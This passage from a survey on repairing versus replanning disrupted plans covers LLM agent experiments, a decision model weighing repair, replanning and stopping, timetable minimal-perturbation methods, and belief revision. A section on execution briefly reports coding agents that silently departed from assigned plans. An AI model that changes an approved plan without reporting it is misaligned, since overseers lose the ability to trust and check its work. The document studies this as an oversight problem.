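| Several items: average edits | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Several items: slots kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

With one item missing, replanning succeeded in 485 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484, which is too close to rank them. The difference in edits is much clearer, and it remains in the 346 cases where both produced a valid itinerary, with replanning averaging 6.8 edits and IPyHOPPER 1.0.

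IPyHOPPER averaged exactly one edit per unavailable item in both sets of cases. Every valid repair needs at least that many, so each of its successful repairs was as small as possible, although Yuan and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees this. It also follows that no successful repair needed a knock-on change, such as moving a museum visit because the new flight lands later. The version tested searched for replacements only for the unavailable items, so cases that needed wider changes were probably among its failures.

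The two programs mostly failed on different cases. An executor that tried IPyHOPPER first and replanned only when that failed would have solved 373 of the 375 solvable cases with one missing item, and 197 of the 200 with several. The executor would need a reliable way to check itineraries. It would also need a time limit, because IPyHOPPER typically took about two seconds but ran until the 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several missing items.

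Whether a method refused impossible requests depended heavily on the language model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, replanning repaired 338 of the solvable cases and local editing repaired 318, but replanning refused only 85 of the 125 impossible requests, while local editing refused them all. With Qwen 3.8 Flash, local editing refused only 60 of the 125. All the impossible requests had the same kind of hotel conflict, so refusing every one does not show that a program can recognize impossible requests in general.

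Yuan and colleagues also warn that the disruptions were artificial and that the programs differed in more than their strategy, for example in how many attempts they had. The results are good evidence that replanning changes far more than necessary when nothing discourages it, but weaker evidence about which strategy succeeds more often.

### Why small damage favours repair

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives a general rule for choosing between repair, replanning and stopping. The paper is a preprint by a single author at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm. Tewari tested the mathematics numerically on thousands of random examples and found no violations, but did not test the rule on agents.

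Suppose the plan has n actions left and the disruption affects a share d of them. Tewari gives the three options these payoffs:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·n·δ_R(d)
- Replan: V − c_P − σ·n·δ_P
- Abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan that is still available. Replanning finds this plan but uses computing worth c_P. Repair uses computing worth c_R(d) and produces a plan that is worse by Δ(d). The repaired plan is at distance n·δ_R(d) from the old plan and the replanned one is at distance n·δ_P, measured by the action distance of Fox and colleagues. The stability price σ is the loss, per unit of that distance, to the people and systems that rely on the old plan. W is the value of giving up on the plan, which can include handing the problem to a person.

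When d is 0, repair takes no work and changes nothing, so it is better than replanning. As d grows, all three deductions for repair grow, while the payoff for replanning stays the same. The payoff for repair can therefore fall below the payoff for replanning only once, at some threshold value of d. The executor should repair below that threshold and replan above it. If W is greater than the payoff for replanning, the executor should never replan, and should repair until the damage is so great that abandoning is better.

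Tewari illustrates the model with a plan that has 30 actions left and a V of 40. Replanning costs 3 and gives a plan at distance 24. If half of the actions are affected, repair costs 2.6, loses 2.8 in quality and gives a plan at distance 3.75. The payoffs are then:

| Stability price | Repair | Replan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 |
| 0.25 | 33.6 | 31.0 |

The same damage calls for replanning when change carries no penalty and for repair when the penalty is 0.25 per unit of change, with the two options breaking even at 0.12. With no penalty, replanning becomes the better choice in this example once more than 32% of the actions are damaged. That threshold rises to 65% with a penalty of 0.25, and with a penalty of 0.67 or more, repair is better however great the damage.

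The stability penalty has the same weaknesses as the action distance it is based on, so R1, which verifies the copy only after deleting the old data, gets a penalty of 0. A penalty also lets the executor make any change if the gain is large enough. That may be reasonable when a change inconveniences other people, but not when the overseer has ruled it out altogether.

### How far the damage spreads

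A broken action can affect the actions that depend on it, directly or through other actions, so the executor has to check all of them again, along with the broken action. Tewari calls these actions the validation footprint, and d is their share of the remaining plan.

Let R(G) be the number of pairs of actions in the dependency graph G where one depends on the other. If each of the n actions is equally likely to break, the expected footprint is

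1 + R(G)/n.

The 1 stands for the broken action, and R(G)/n is the average number of actions that depend on it. In a plan of ten actions where each depends on the one before, nine actions depend on the first, eight on the second, and so on, which makes 45 dependent pairs. The expected footprint is 1 + 45/10 = 5.5 actions. If the ten actions are independent, there are no such pairs and the footprint is always 1. Two separate chains of five actions give an expected footprint of 3. A single failure therefore affects 55% of the serial plan on average but only 10% of the independent one, so repair is much more likely to be the right choice for the independent plan.

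The footprint can overstate the damage. If the replacement for a cancelled flight lands at the same time, the later bookings still work. The footprint can also leave out what the overseer cares about. In the server plan, nothing depends on the failed verification, so its footprint is one action, the smallest possible, and losing a safety check counts in this model as one of the mildest kinds of damage.

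The executor may not know the extent of the damage without checking, which takes time. Tewari shows that checking is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. In the example with a price of 0.25, suppose the damage is equally likely to affect 30% or 80% of the actions. Repair is then worth 36.7 or 28.2, against 31 for replanning. Without checking, the best choice is to repair, for an average of 32.4. An executor that checks first can repair at 30% and replan at 80%, for an average of 33.9, so the check is worth up to about 1.4. If both possibilities are above the threshold, the executor should replan without checking.

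### When new plans cost nothing

As language models improve, making a new plan may take almost no computation. In Tewari's model, if c_P and the stability price are both 0, the threshold is also 0 and the executor replans after every disturbance. Repair can have only two advantages in the model, less computation and less change. When c_P is 0, repair no longer saves computation, so only a positive stability price can preserve the old plan. With half of the actions affected, the break-even stability price in the example rises from 0.12 to 0.27 when c_P falls to 0.

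The one exception is when small repairs are also free and lose no quality. The executor then has no reason to prefer a new plan and may still patch minor damage.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption that replanning always finds the best available plan, which real planners don't always do. Even the best replanner in the travel experiment failed to revise 4% of the solvable itineraries with one missing item and 7% of those with several. Tewari has a version of the model that includes such failures, which in effect make an unreliable planner more expensive. Still, the practical advice seems sound. Designers who want executors to keep approved plans should say so explicitly, because planning may not stay costly enough to encourage this by accident. The model does not specify what price to put on changing a plan.

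### Patch debt

Tewari also considers plans that fail repeatedly. Small mismatches between the plan and the world build up, and the executor can tolerate them, repair the plan or replace it. Because every revision has drawbacks, it is often best to keep following a slightly outdated plan that the executor would not choose if starting afresh.

Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan a little harder to work with, and calls the number of repairs since the last fresh plan "patch debt". The term follows "technical debt", programmers' name for the extra work that quick fixes cause later. A repair removes the current mismatch but adds to the patch debt, while replanning clears both.

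In one of Tewari's examples, each repair adds 0.09 to the plan's running cost in every later period, and replanning costs at most 3.45 more than another repair. For an executor that has already made five repairs, a sixth would bring the added running cost to 0.54 per period. If nothing else breaks, replanning instead would save enough to cover its extra cost within eight periods, even with future costs discounted by 5% per period. However, if the added running cost levels off at a low enough value as repairs accumulate, repairing forever can be the best policy.

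It is plausible that hurried fixes add to a plan's debt, but a careful repair can simplify the plan and reduce that debt. Overseers face a further problem, because many small repairs can add up to a plan that no one would have approved.

### How replanning changes web agents' plans

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, measured how replanning affects the plans of agents that operate websites. They used 104 tasks on live sites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. Each task had a human reference plan based on steps that experts had marked as necessary. A small language model, gpt-5-nano, wrote a plan either in ordinary language or in a form based on PDDL, and could replan once after getting stuck.

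| | Ordinary language: before | After | PDDL: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference steps matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Reference steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's steps with no counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

After replanning, both kinds of plan matched the human reference less closely. The ordinary-language plans gained more steps that the reference lacked, and the PDDL plans lost steps that it contained. The agents still completed more tasks, because they had learned how the site worked.

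Part of this drift may come from the instructions. An agent that decided its old plan was salvageable had to list only the remaining steps, so some of the "missing" steps may already have been complete. Aghzal and colleagues also compared the new plans with a human's plan rather than the agent's earlier one, so the figures are not plan distances in the usual sense. They still show that an agent can become more successful while its plan becomes less like the one a person would expect.

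Agents can also depart from a plan without reporting the change. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that coding agents told to work through phases in an unhelpful order tended to use a better order of their own. Repeating the plan every five steps made one model, DeepSeek-V3, follow it more closely. A penalty on revisions has no effect on unreported changes, so the overseer also needs to compare the agent's actions with the plan during execution.

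### When another repair does harm

An executor with low confidence in its repair may keep revising it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study loops in which a checker reviews a plan and a repairer revises it, and both make mistakes. The checker may reject a good plan, the repairer may then break it, and the checker may accept the broken version.

Suppose a repair fixes an invalid plan with probability α and breaks a valid one with probability β. If the executor believes that the plan is valid with probability b, another repair changes the chance of having a valid plan by

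(1 − b)·α − b·β.

Another repair raises the chance of a valid plan only while b is below α/(α + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.75. At b = 0.8, another repair would lower that chance by 2 percentage points. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, a stopping rule based on this formula produced valid results 60.6 percentage points more often than always repairing five times, and it averaged 0.72 repairs.

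When the stopping rule is met, the loop commits to the current plan. But the limit is only the point where further repair stops helping, and in this example a plan at the limit still has a one in four chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable for a mathematics exercise, but the executor should ask before deleting the only other copy of the data.

### Stopping to ask

The executor can stop only if it notices that something is wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (*When Tools Fail*, 2026) tested language-model agents on tasks where one of their tools failed. For a quarter of the tasks, no other tool could do the job, so if the failure was permanent, success meant stopping cleanly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 77% of all tasks when the tools worked, 27% when a tool permanently returned an error, and only 6% when a tool kept returning wrong answers that looked normal. Warning the model that tools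 might fail raised its success rate to 39.5% with permanent errors and 25% with wrong answers.

The case for stopping to ask is strongest when waiting does little harm and the next step is hard to undo. In the server migration, a good time to pause is just after the copy, when both servers hold the data, traffic still goes to the old one, and users notice nothing. Once the executor has deleted the old copy, asking can't bring it back. The value of stopping therefore changes during execution, though it is constant in Tewari's basic model, and an executor should work it out before each irreversible step.

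Asking also takes up the overseer's time, and some of that time doesn't depend on the size of the change. The overseer has to recall the plan, understand the failure and look at the proposal even if only one step is different. Tewari accounts for this by subtracting a fixed amount for each re-approval, on top of the price per change. This doesn't affect the choice between repair and replanning, since both need re-approval, but it makes both less attractive relative to stopping. In the earlier example with a price of 0.25, repair was worth 33.6 and replanning 31. If stopping is worth 30 and the fixed amount is 5, these values fall to 28.6 and 26, and stopping becomes the best option.

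That conclusion depends on the assumption in Tewari's model that stopping requires no review. If stopping means asking the overseer what to do, the overseer still has to study the problem, so the value of stopping should be lower as well. The fixed effort of review also gives the executor a reason to carry on with a damaged plan, because continuing is then the only option that needs no one's attention.

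Asking users questions too often can make their answers worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up reviewing their agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of those, users had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompts did not make clear what a command would do to the files.

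Reviewers get fewer questions when they approve whole plans instead of single steps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plan summaries and displays of exact changes give reviewers the most information, but most approval requests in current products show only a single raw command. A repair that stays close to the approved plan is easy to show as a summary or a display of changes. For R3, the executor could report that the copy has used up the scratch space, propose attaching the extra disk, and say that the other steps stay in their approved order.

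An overseer can also check whether such approvals reflect careful review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and testing them with seriously wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. A reviewer who approves R1 in such a test has probably checked that all four steps are present without noticing that the deletion now comes before the verification.

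## Changing as few assignments as possible in schedules and timetables

When a university loses a lecture room in the middle of term, every class still has to take place. The repair changes only rooms and hours, and it can't drop a class the way R2 drops the verification. This makes changes easier to count than in a plan of actions. It also helps the overseer and the executor agree on limits before anything goes wrong.

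### The minimal perturbation problem

Researchers often model a timetable as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can occur together. A solution gives each variable a value from its domain and satisfies every constraint. In a timetable, each class can be a variable whose value is a room and an hour, and one constraint is that two classes can't use the same room at the same time.

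A dynamic constraint satisfaction problem is a sequence of constraint satisfaction problems, each made by adding constraints to the previous one or removing them. In a timetable, losing a room adds the constraint that no class may use it. Removing a constraint never invalidates the old solution, so only additions can make a repair necessary.

The minimal perturbation problem is to find a solution to the changed problem that differs as little as possible from the old one. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of variables whose values differ between the two solutions s and s′:

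H(s, s′) = |{x : s(x) ≠ s′(x)}|.

In *Integer Programming for Minimal Perturbation Problems in University Course Timetabling*, Phillips, Walker and colleagues credit El Sakkout, Richards and Wallace with the first comprehensive treatment of the problem, published in 1998.

### A timetable that loses a room

Suppose a college has a large room with 100 seats, a medium one with 50 and a small one with 20. It teaches four classes at 9 and 10 o'clock, and no student takes more than one of them. Algebra has 40 students, Biology 80, Chemistry 15 and Drama 12.

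The college then loses the medium room, where Algebra meets at 9. Algebra now fits only in the large room, but Chemistry is there at 9 and Biology at 10, so moving Algebra alone is impossible. There are four slots left for the four classes, and only four ways to fill them:

| Timetable | Algebra | Biology | Chemistry | Drama | Classes changed | Students with a new hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
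| Original | medium, 9 | large, 10 | large, 9 | small, 9 | – | – |
| T1 | large, 9 | large, 10 | small, 10 | small, 9 | 2 | 15 |
| T2 | large, 9 | large, 10 | small, 9 | small, 10 | 3 | 12 |
| T3 | large, 10 | large, 9 | small, 10 | small, 9 | 3 | 135 |
| T4 | large, 10 | large, 9 | small, 9 | small, 10 | 4 | 132 |

T1 is the closest repair. Algebra takes over the large room at 9, and Chemistry moves to the small room at 10.

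A real university can't list every possibility this way. The University of Auckland's 2010 timetable had about 2,300 classes, 72 rooms and 50 hours a week. If one class loses its room and the repair moves one other class, there are already about 30 billion combinations.

### Searching for the closest timetable

Gérard Verfaillie and Thomas Schiex published a method in 1994 that reuses the old solution through local changes. It gives the unplaced class a slot, removes any classes that conflict with it, and then finds places for those without moving the first class. If that fails, it tries another slot. In the example, it could put Algebra in the large room at 9 and move Chemistry to the small room, which is free at 10. This gives T1. But if it tried the large room at 10 first, it would remove Biology. Biology would then take the large room at 9, Chemistry would have to go to the small room,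 and the result would be T3. The method keeps much of the old solution, but it stops at the first new solution it finds, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

Branch and bound provides that guarantee. The program assigns slots to classes one at a time and counts the changes so far. Once it has found T1, with two changes, it abandons any partial timetable that already has two. For example, if Algebra moves to the large room at 10, Biology has to move too, so the program can abandon that timetable without placing Chemistry or Drama. Barták, Müller and Rudová combined branch and bound with a search heuristic in 2004. Phillips and colleagues believe this was the first study of minimal perturbation in university course timetabling.

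The same three researchers replaced this with a faster method, iterative forward search, in *Minimal Perturbation Problem in Course Timetabling* (2005). It also places one class at a time and removes any that conflict with it, but it never fixes a class permanently. It records past conflicts to avoid repeating the same changes, and gives priority to slots that keep the timetable close to the original. Purdue University has used it for its own timetables. Because it is a form of local search, it can't prove that no closer timetable exists.

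Phillips and colleagues use integer programming, which finds the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints. Their program starts with a failure, an hour in which some class has no room, and considers only a small neighbourhood of classes, rooms and nearby hours. It finds the largest number of these classes that it can place. If that is no more than before, it enlarges the neighbourhood. Otherwise it solves the problem again to place the same number with the least disruption, then goes on to the next failure. The program solves each step exactly, but the whole repair may not change the timetable as little as possible, because the program deals with failures one after another and a larger neighbourhood might have allowed less disruption.

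### Schedules with start times

In factory schedules, how far a job moves often matters as well as whether it moves. In 2000, El Sakkout and Wallace proposed a method for this called probe backtrack search. It uses linear programming, which is fast, to find start times as close as possible to the original ones while ignoring the limits on machines. When the resulting schedule has jobs that need the same machine at once, the search tries each order in turn and recalculates the start times.

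Suppose a machine has one-hour jobs A, B and C at 9, 10 and 11, an idle hour, and then job D at 13. The machine breaks down and is unavailable until 10. The first proposal moves only A, to 10, for a total change of one hour, but A then overlaps with B. If A goes first, the next proposal moves B to 11, where it overlaps with C. If C then follows B, it moves to 12, and the schedule works with a total change of three hours.

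Each proposal also gives a lower bound on the total, because respecting the machine limits cannot reduce it. The search can therefore abandon any branch whose proposal is no better than the best schedule so far. In this example the minimum is three hours, which can be achieved in four ways. One delays A, B and C by an hour each, and another delays only A, by three hours.

### Tests on university timetables

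Phillips and colleagues tested their program on Auckland's timetables. The first four rows below come from building new timetables, before publication. In the last row, the university loses two rooms after publication. A class here means one weekly meeting of a course.

| Timetable | Classes without a place | Room changes | Changes of hour or day | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, semester 1 | 26 | 4 | 33 | 0.9 |
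| 2010, semester 2 | 23 | 3 | 33 | 0.5 |
| 2013, semester 1 | 33 | 0 | 52 | 5.2 |
| 2013, semester 2 | 110 | 2 | 140 | 33.2 |
| 2013, two rooms lost | 52 | 54 | 38 | 5.9 |

The program found a place for every class in all five cases, and most moves were by a single hour. In the last case it reported a disruption score of 44, which is the number of hours by which it moved classes, so the 54 room changes added nothing to the score.

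More recent work uses maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), an extension of the SAT problem in which the solver must satisfy every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible. In a repair, the hard clauses can represent the timetable's rules and the soft clauses the old assignments to keep. Lemos, Monteiro and Lynce (2020), in *Minimal Perturbation in University Timetabling with Maximum Satisfiability*, tested this on problems from a 2019 international timetabling competition. Their solver found an initial timetable for 20 of the 30 problems within 6,000 seconds. They then made random rooms or hours unavailable, 50 times for each problem, and each time the solver found a repair as close as possible to the original timetable. The average time per problem ranged from 40 seconds to about an hour and a half.

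The tests show that exact repair is possible for large timetables, but they are less informative about how much a repair changes. The timetables from one university, with about 494 classes each, needed 18 to 20 changes on average after losing rooms and over 6,400 after losing hours. The larger figure can't be a number of classes, but it may count changes in the solver's true-or-false variables, of which each class has many. Lemos and colleagues attribute the larger figure to rules requiring certain classes to share an hour or a day, so that moving one forces the others to move. Across all the problems, however, the number of classes under such rules explained only 11% of the variation in the number of changes.

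Staying close to the old timetable can also make the new one worse. If a class loses the best hour of the week, the closest repair may move it to an unpopular hour, while a planner starting afresh would rearrange several classes and lose no quality. Lemos and colleagues minimize changes first and use quality only to break ties. They also describe two tools that instead compute every timetable whose quality can't be improved without more changes. One tool uses integer programming and the other uses answer set programming, which derives solutions from logical rules. An overseer can then choose from a short list without deciding in advance how much weight to give stability.

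### Approving a limit on repairs in advance

An overseer who allows "at most three changes, otherwise ask" can't be sure that a repair within this limit will exist. Super solutions provide this assurance. In *Robust Solutions for Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization*, Hebrard, Hnich and Walsh call a solution an (a, b)-super solution if, whenever at most a variables lose their current values, another solution gives those variables new values and changes at most b others.

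The original college timetable is a (1, 1)-super solution. If Biology loses the large room at 10, it can take the large room at 9, and Chemistry can move to an empty slot. Any other class that loses its slot can move to an empty one without affecting other classes. If the college had put Chemistry in the small room at 10 from the start, the timetable would have been a (1, 0)-super solution, because Biology could then move alone too. Losing the medium room would also have required only one change, moving Algebra to the large room at 9. But the Chemistry students would have had to attend at the later hour even if nothing went wrong.

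An overseer could approve such a timetable together with its limit. Hebrard and colleagues also allow restrictions on which variables may lose their values, which variables a repair may change, and which new values it may use. The overseer can therefore forbid repairs from moving examinations, or allow them to move events only to later times.

The guarantee covers only the loss of current values, but losing a room removes every slot in that room, including ones a repair might have used. Requiring the new slot to be in a different room would help. The guarantee also covers only the first disruption. Once the college has lost the medium room, its four classes fill all the remaining slots, so losing another slot would leave one class without a slot.

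Making a schedule robust usually makes it longer. Hebrard and colleagues measured the increase on small factory schedules where a machine could break down for two or four units of time. Schedules in which any one affected activity could move without disturbing the others took 4% longer than the shortest possible schedule in the easiest setting and up to 57% longer in the hardest. Allowing one further change reduced the increase in the hardest setting to 35%. Even without lengthening the shortest schedule, they could increase the number of activities with a small repair by 50% to 250%.

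Super solutions are also hard to find. Deciding whether an (a, b)-super solution exists is NP-complete for any fixed a, and it can be hard even when an ordinary solution is easy to find. *A solution robustness approach applied to network optimization problems* (2021) reports a similar increase in difficulty for two network problems when the first solution has to allow for later changes. A search for a super solution has to look for a repair for every possible loss, and with 100 classes and a = 2 there are 5,050 possible losses. Hebrard, Hnich and Walsh (2005), in *Improved algorithm for finding (a,b)-super solutions*, acknowledge that earlier methods were often limited to toy problems.

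Their improved algorithm relies on a result about neighbours, meaning variables that share a constraint. If there is a repair with at most b further changes, then there is one in which every changed variable is at most b steps from a variable that lost its value. In principle, an overseer could use this to work out in advance who might have to move. But in a timetable where any two classes might compete for the same room, all classes are neighbours, so the result doesn't rule anyone out.

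### Rejoining the old schedule

Another way to limit a repair is to set a time by which it must end. In match-up scheduling, the executor follows the original schedule until a disruption occurs, then rebuilds only enough of it to rejoin the original at a later time. From then on, everyone can rely on the original again. Bean, Birge and colleagues (1991), in *Matchup Scheduling with Multiple Resources, Release Dates and Disruptions*, developed this approach for problems with several resources.

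In the factory example, the executor can rejoin the schedule at 13, when job D starts, because the idle hour absorbs the delay. Without idle time, the delay would continue through the rest of the day unless the executor dropped a job or found another machine. Sato and Suwa (2011), in *Match-up Scheduling under Dynamic Job Shop Environments*, therefore put time buffers into the schedule in advance.

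The robot that used STRIPS also tried to return to a state from which its plan could continue, but match-up scheduling adds a deadline. For the server, the overseer could require the executor to rejoin the approved sequence of states before deleting the old copy. R3 would meet this requirement as soon as the extra disk was in place. The deadline rules out R1, which rejoins the approved states only at the end, after the deletion, and R2, which never rejoins them.

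### Who bears the changes

T1 is the best repair for the college if every changed class counts the same. T2 changes more classes, but it gives only the 12 Drama students a new hour, while T1 gives the 15 Chemistry students one. The Algebra students only change rooms in either repair, as do the Chemistry students in T2. If the Chemistry teacher has another job at 10, she could lose it under T1, but T1's Hamming distance would still be 2.

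Fixing a problem with one class often means moving a different one. In another Auckland test, an introductory sociology course and a law course attracted far more students than expected and needed larger rooms for five weekly classes. To free a room for the Friday law class, the program moved a statistics class an hour earlier. Phillips and colleagues say such moves are common because some classes have fewer possible hours than others. A teacher who can teach at many hours may therefore have to move repeatedly.

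The repair also depends on what the program counts. In this test, the closest repair moved six classes by an hour each, but three courses that had met at a regular hour no longer did. When the program gave priority to regular hours, it moved seven classes by an hour and one to a different day, and every course that had met at a regular hour still did. All three weekly law classes, for example, moved one hour later. This repair had a disruption score of 9 instead of 6, but many students would probably find it easier to live with.

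Total disruption also doesn't show how evenly a repair spreads the burden. Both factory repairs described earlier cause three hours of delay in total, but the first delays three customers by an hour each and the second delays one customer by three hours. The second has the smaller Hamming distance because it moves only one job. Rener, Salassa and T'Kindt (2025) study schedules with limits on both the total and the largest single disruption in *Single machine rescheduling for new orders with maximum and total time disruption*. A limit of one hour per job would allow only the first repair. Phillips and colleagues suggest giving human timetablers several repairs that balance total disruption and fairness differently.

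*Weighted super solutions for constraint programs* makes the related criticism that super solutions limit the number of further changes but not the loss they cause. In an auction, for instance, the seller may want to know that any repair will still bring in enough revenue. An overseer could likewise approve two limits, one on how many people may have to move and one on the harm to any one person.

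Such a limit also has to apply across successive repairs. Maenhout and Vanhoucke (2023), in *Dynamic personnel rescheduling*, point out that research on staff schedules has typically assumed a single decision with all disruptions known, while companies actually face new disruptions over time. Small changes to a person's hours can add up, just as small repairs to a plan can, so the executor would have to measure each person's changes against the schedule the overseer approved. It would also have to keep a running total of changes, because moving a shift and later moving it back disrupts a nurse's week twice.

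## Minimal change in theories of belief revision

Nebel and Koehler compared how hard it is to keep as much as possible of an old plan with how hard it is to do the same for an old theory. Belief revision researchers study how a theory, meaning an agent's set of beliefs, should change when the agent learns something that contradicts it. Logic requires the agent to give something up but usually doesn't determine what. The traditional answer is to change no more than necessary. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott finds the same idea in the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote in 1951 that we accommodate awkward evidence by disturbing our beliefs as little as possible.

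### The AGM postulates

The standard theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences.

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains all of its own logical consequences. An agent who believes that the train is on time therefore also believes that the train is on time or the station clock is gold. Revising K by a new sentence φ gives a new belief set K ∗ φ. The theory has eight postulates, which amount to the following:

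- The new set contains all of its own logical consequences.
- It contains φ.
- If φ does not contradict K, the agent adds φ and whatever follows, and gives up nothing.
- The new set is consistent unless φ contradicts itself.
- Logically equivalent inputs give the same new set.
- Revising by "φ and ψ" gives the same result as revising by φ and then adding ψ, provided that ψ does not contradict K ∗ φ.

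Adam Grove showed in 1988 how to picture this with possible worlds. A possible world settles every basic statement, or atom, as true or false. The worlds that fit the agent's present beliefs are in the centre, and all others lie at various distances around them. Suppose an agent believes that Mary is at the station and that her train is on time. It might order the four possible worlds like this:

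| Distance | Mary | Train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the station | on time |
| 1 | elsewhere | on time |
| 2 | at the station | late |
| 3 | elsewhere | late |

If the agent learns that the train is late, it moves to the closest world where this is true, so it still believes that Mary is at the station. If several worlds tie for closest, it believes only what is true in all of them. In symbols,

[K ∗ φ] = min([φ], ≤_K),

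where [φ] is the set of worlds in which φ is true and ≤_K is the agent's ordering. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, gives the theorem that connects the picture with the postulates. A way of revising beliefs satisfies all eight exactly when it comes from orderings of this kind, one for each belief set.

### When the world changes

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates suits every application. They distinguished revision, where the agent gets new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, where the world has changed and the agent's beliefs must change to match.

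In their best-known example, an agent looks into a badly lit room that contains a book and a magazine. It can see that one is on the table and the other on the floor, but not which is which. The agent then receives the input "the book is on the floor".

If the input comes from someone who has had a better look, nothing has moved, and the agent should conclude that the magazine is on the table. The AGM postulates give this result because the input is consistent with the agent's beliefs, so the agent adds it to them.

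But suppose the input describes what a robot has just done after being told to make sure the book is on the floor. If the book was on the table, both things are now on the floor. If it was already on the floor, the robot did nothing and the magazine is still on the table. The agent therefore can't tell where the magazine is. Under the AGM postulates, it would still conclude that the magazine is on the table, even though moving the book doesn't move the magazine.

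Update avoids this by changing each possible world separately. Every world w has its own ordering ≤_w, which says how close other worlds are to w. The agent takes the closest φ-worlds to each world it considers possible, and collects the results:

[K ⋄ φ] = the union of min([φ], ≤_w) for all w in [K].

Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* gives an example in which the possible worlds change in different ways. Fred earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance. The agent then learns that he now earns $50,000. In Purchasing, raises of this size are common and promotions are rare, while in Finance such a raise usually comes with a promotion. After the update, the agent still doesn't know Fred's department, but it believes that if he works in Finance, he has a higher rank.

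However, the contrast between a static and a changing world is a little too simple. Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* describes an agent who believes that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then sees Bob leave. The agent should conclude that Alice wasn't there and still isn't. Update fails to give this answer even though the world has changed. It keeps the possibility that Alice was in the office all along, because it never uses the new observation to rule out earlier possibilities. Lang explains that an update describes an action, "make φ true", by a robot that sends no report back, whereas seeing Bob leave is a report.

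Revision can handle this case if the sentences are dated, as in "Bob was in the office at nine", because the truth of a dated sentence doesn't change when Bob moves. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* points out that revision requires the sentences to be static, but the world can change.

### Two measures of closeness

The postulates require an ordering of worlds but don't specify which one. Mukesh Dalal's revision operator counts the atoms whose truth values differ between two worlds. Marianne Winslett's operator, which she designed for reasoning about actions, compares the sets of changed atoms, so one world is closer than another only if its set is a proper subset of the other's.

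Suppose an agent believes that lamps A, B and C are all on, and learns that A is off or B and C are both off. Five worlds fit the new information:

| Lamps now off | Dalal's count | Closest for Dalal? | Closest for Winslett? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | yes |
| B and C | 2 | no | yes |
| A and B | 2 | no | no |
| A and C | 2 | no | no |
| A, B and C | 3 | no | no |

With Dalal's measure, the agent concludes that only A is off. With Winslett's, it concludes that either only A is off or only B and C are, since neither set of changes contains the other. The agent started with a single possible world, so revision and update work the same way here, and the difference comes entirely from the measure.

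Dalal's measure gives a more definite answer, but it counts two changed lamps as a bigger change than one. That is a poor assumption if B and C share a switch. Winslett's measure doesn't make this assumption, but it leaves the agent less certain.

In *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, Eiter and Gottlob analyse how hard such operators are to compute and identify tractable special cases. Researchers disagree about whether update operators should satisfy Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compare ten operators and find that most of them violate most of the postulates, but they consider all but one of the violated postulates undesirable.

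### Does minimal change govern the theory?

There is often more than one way to give up as little as possible. If Q and R together imply P, an agent who stops believing P also has to give up Q or R. *Belief Revision* gives this example and calls the choice between Q and R the main problem for the theory.

Rott shows that one natural way of comparing revisions never ranks one candidate above another when the new information contradicts the old beliefs. On this comparison, one revision changes less than another if the beliefs it adds or removes are only some of those that the other adds or removes.

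To see why, suppose that the agent learns that the train is late. In a sensible revision, it still believes that Mary is at the station and has no opinion about the clock. In a silly one, it also starts believing, for no reason, that the clock is gold. But the silly revision keeps an old belief that the sensible one loses, namely that the train is on time or the clock is gold. The agent held this belief because it thought the train was on time. The sensible revision has to drop it, since together with the train being late it would imply that the clock is gold. Each revision therefore makes a change that the other doesn't, so neither counts as smaller.

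The postulates also do not require the agent to keep anything when the new information contradicts its beliefs. An agent could respond to the late train by forgetting everything else, including where Mary is. Rott calls such revisions "amnesic". In Grove's picture, they result from putting all the worlds outside the centre at the same distance, which the postulates allow.

A common reply is that every AGM revision is minimal in the sense that it selects the closest worlds under some ordering. Rott answers that the ordering in the theorem may be only a technical device, since we could reverse it and say that the agent moves to the farthest worlds, and the mathematics would be the same. This is a good objection to reading minimal change into the postulates, but it is weaker against an operator such as Dalal's, where the distance has a meaning of its own.

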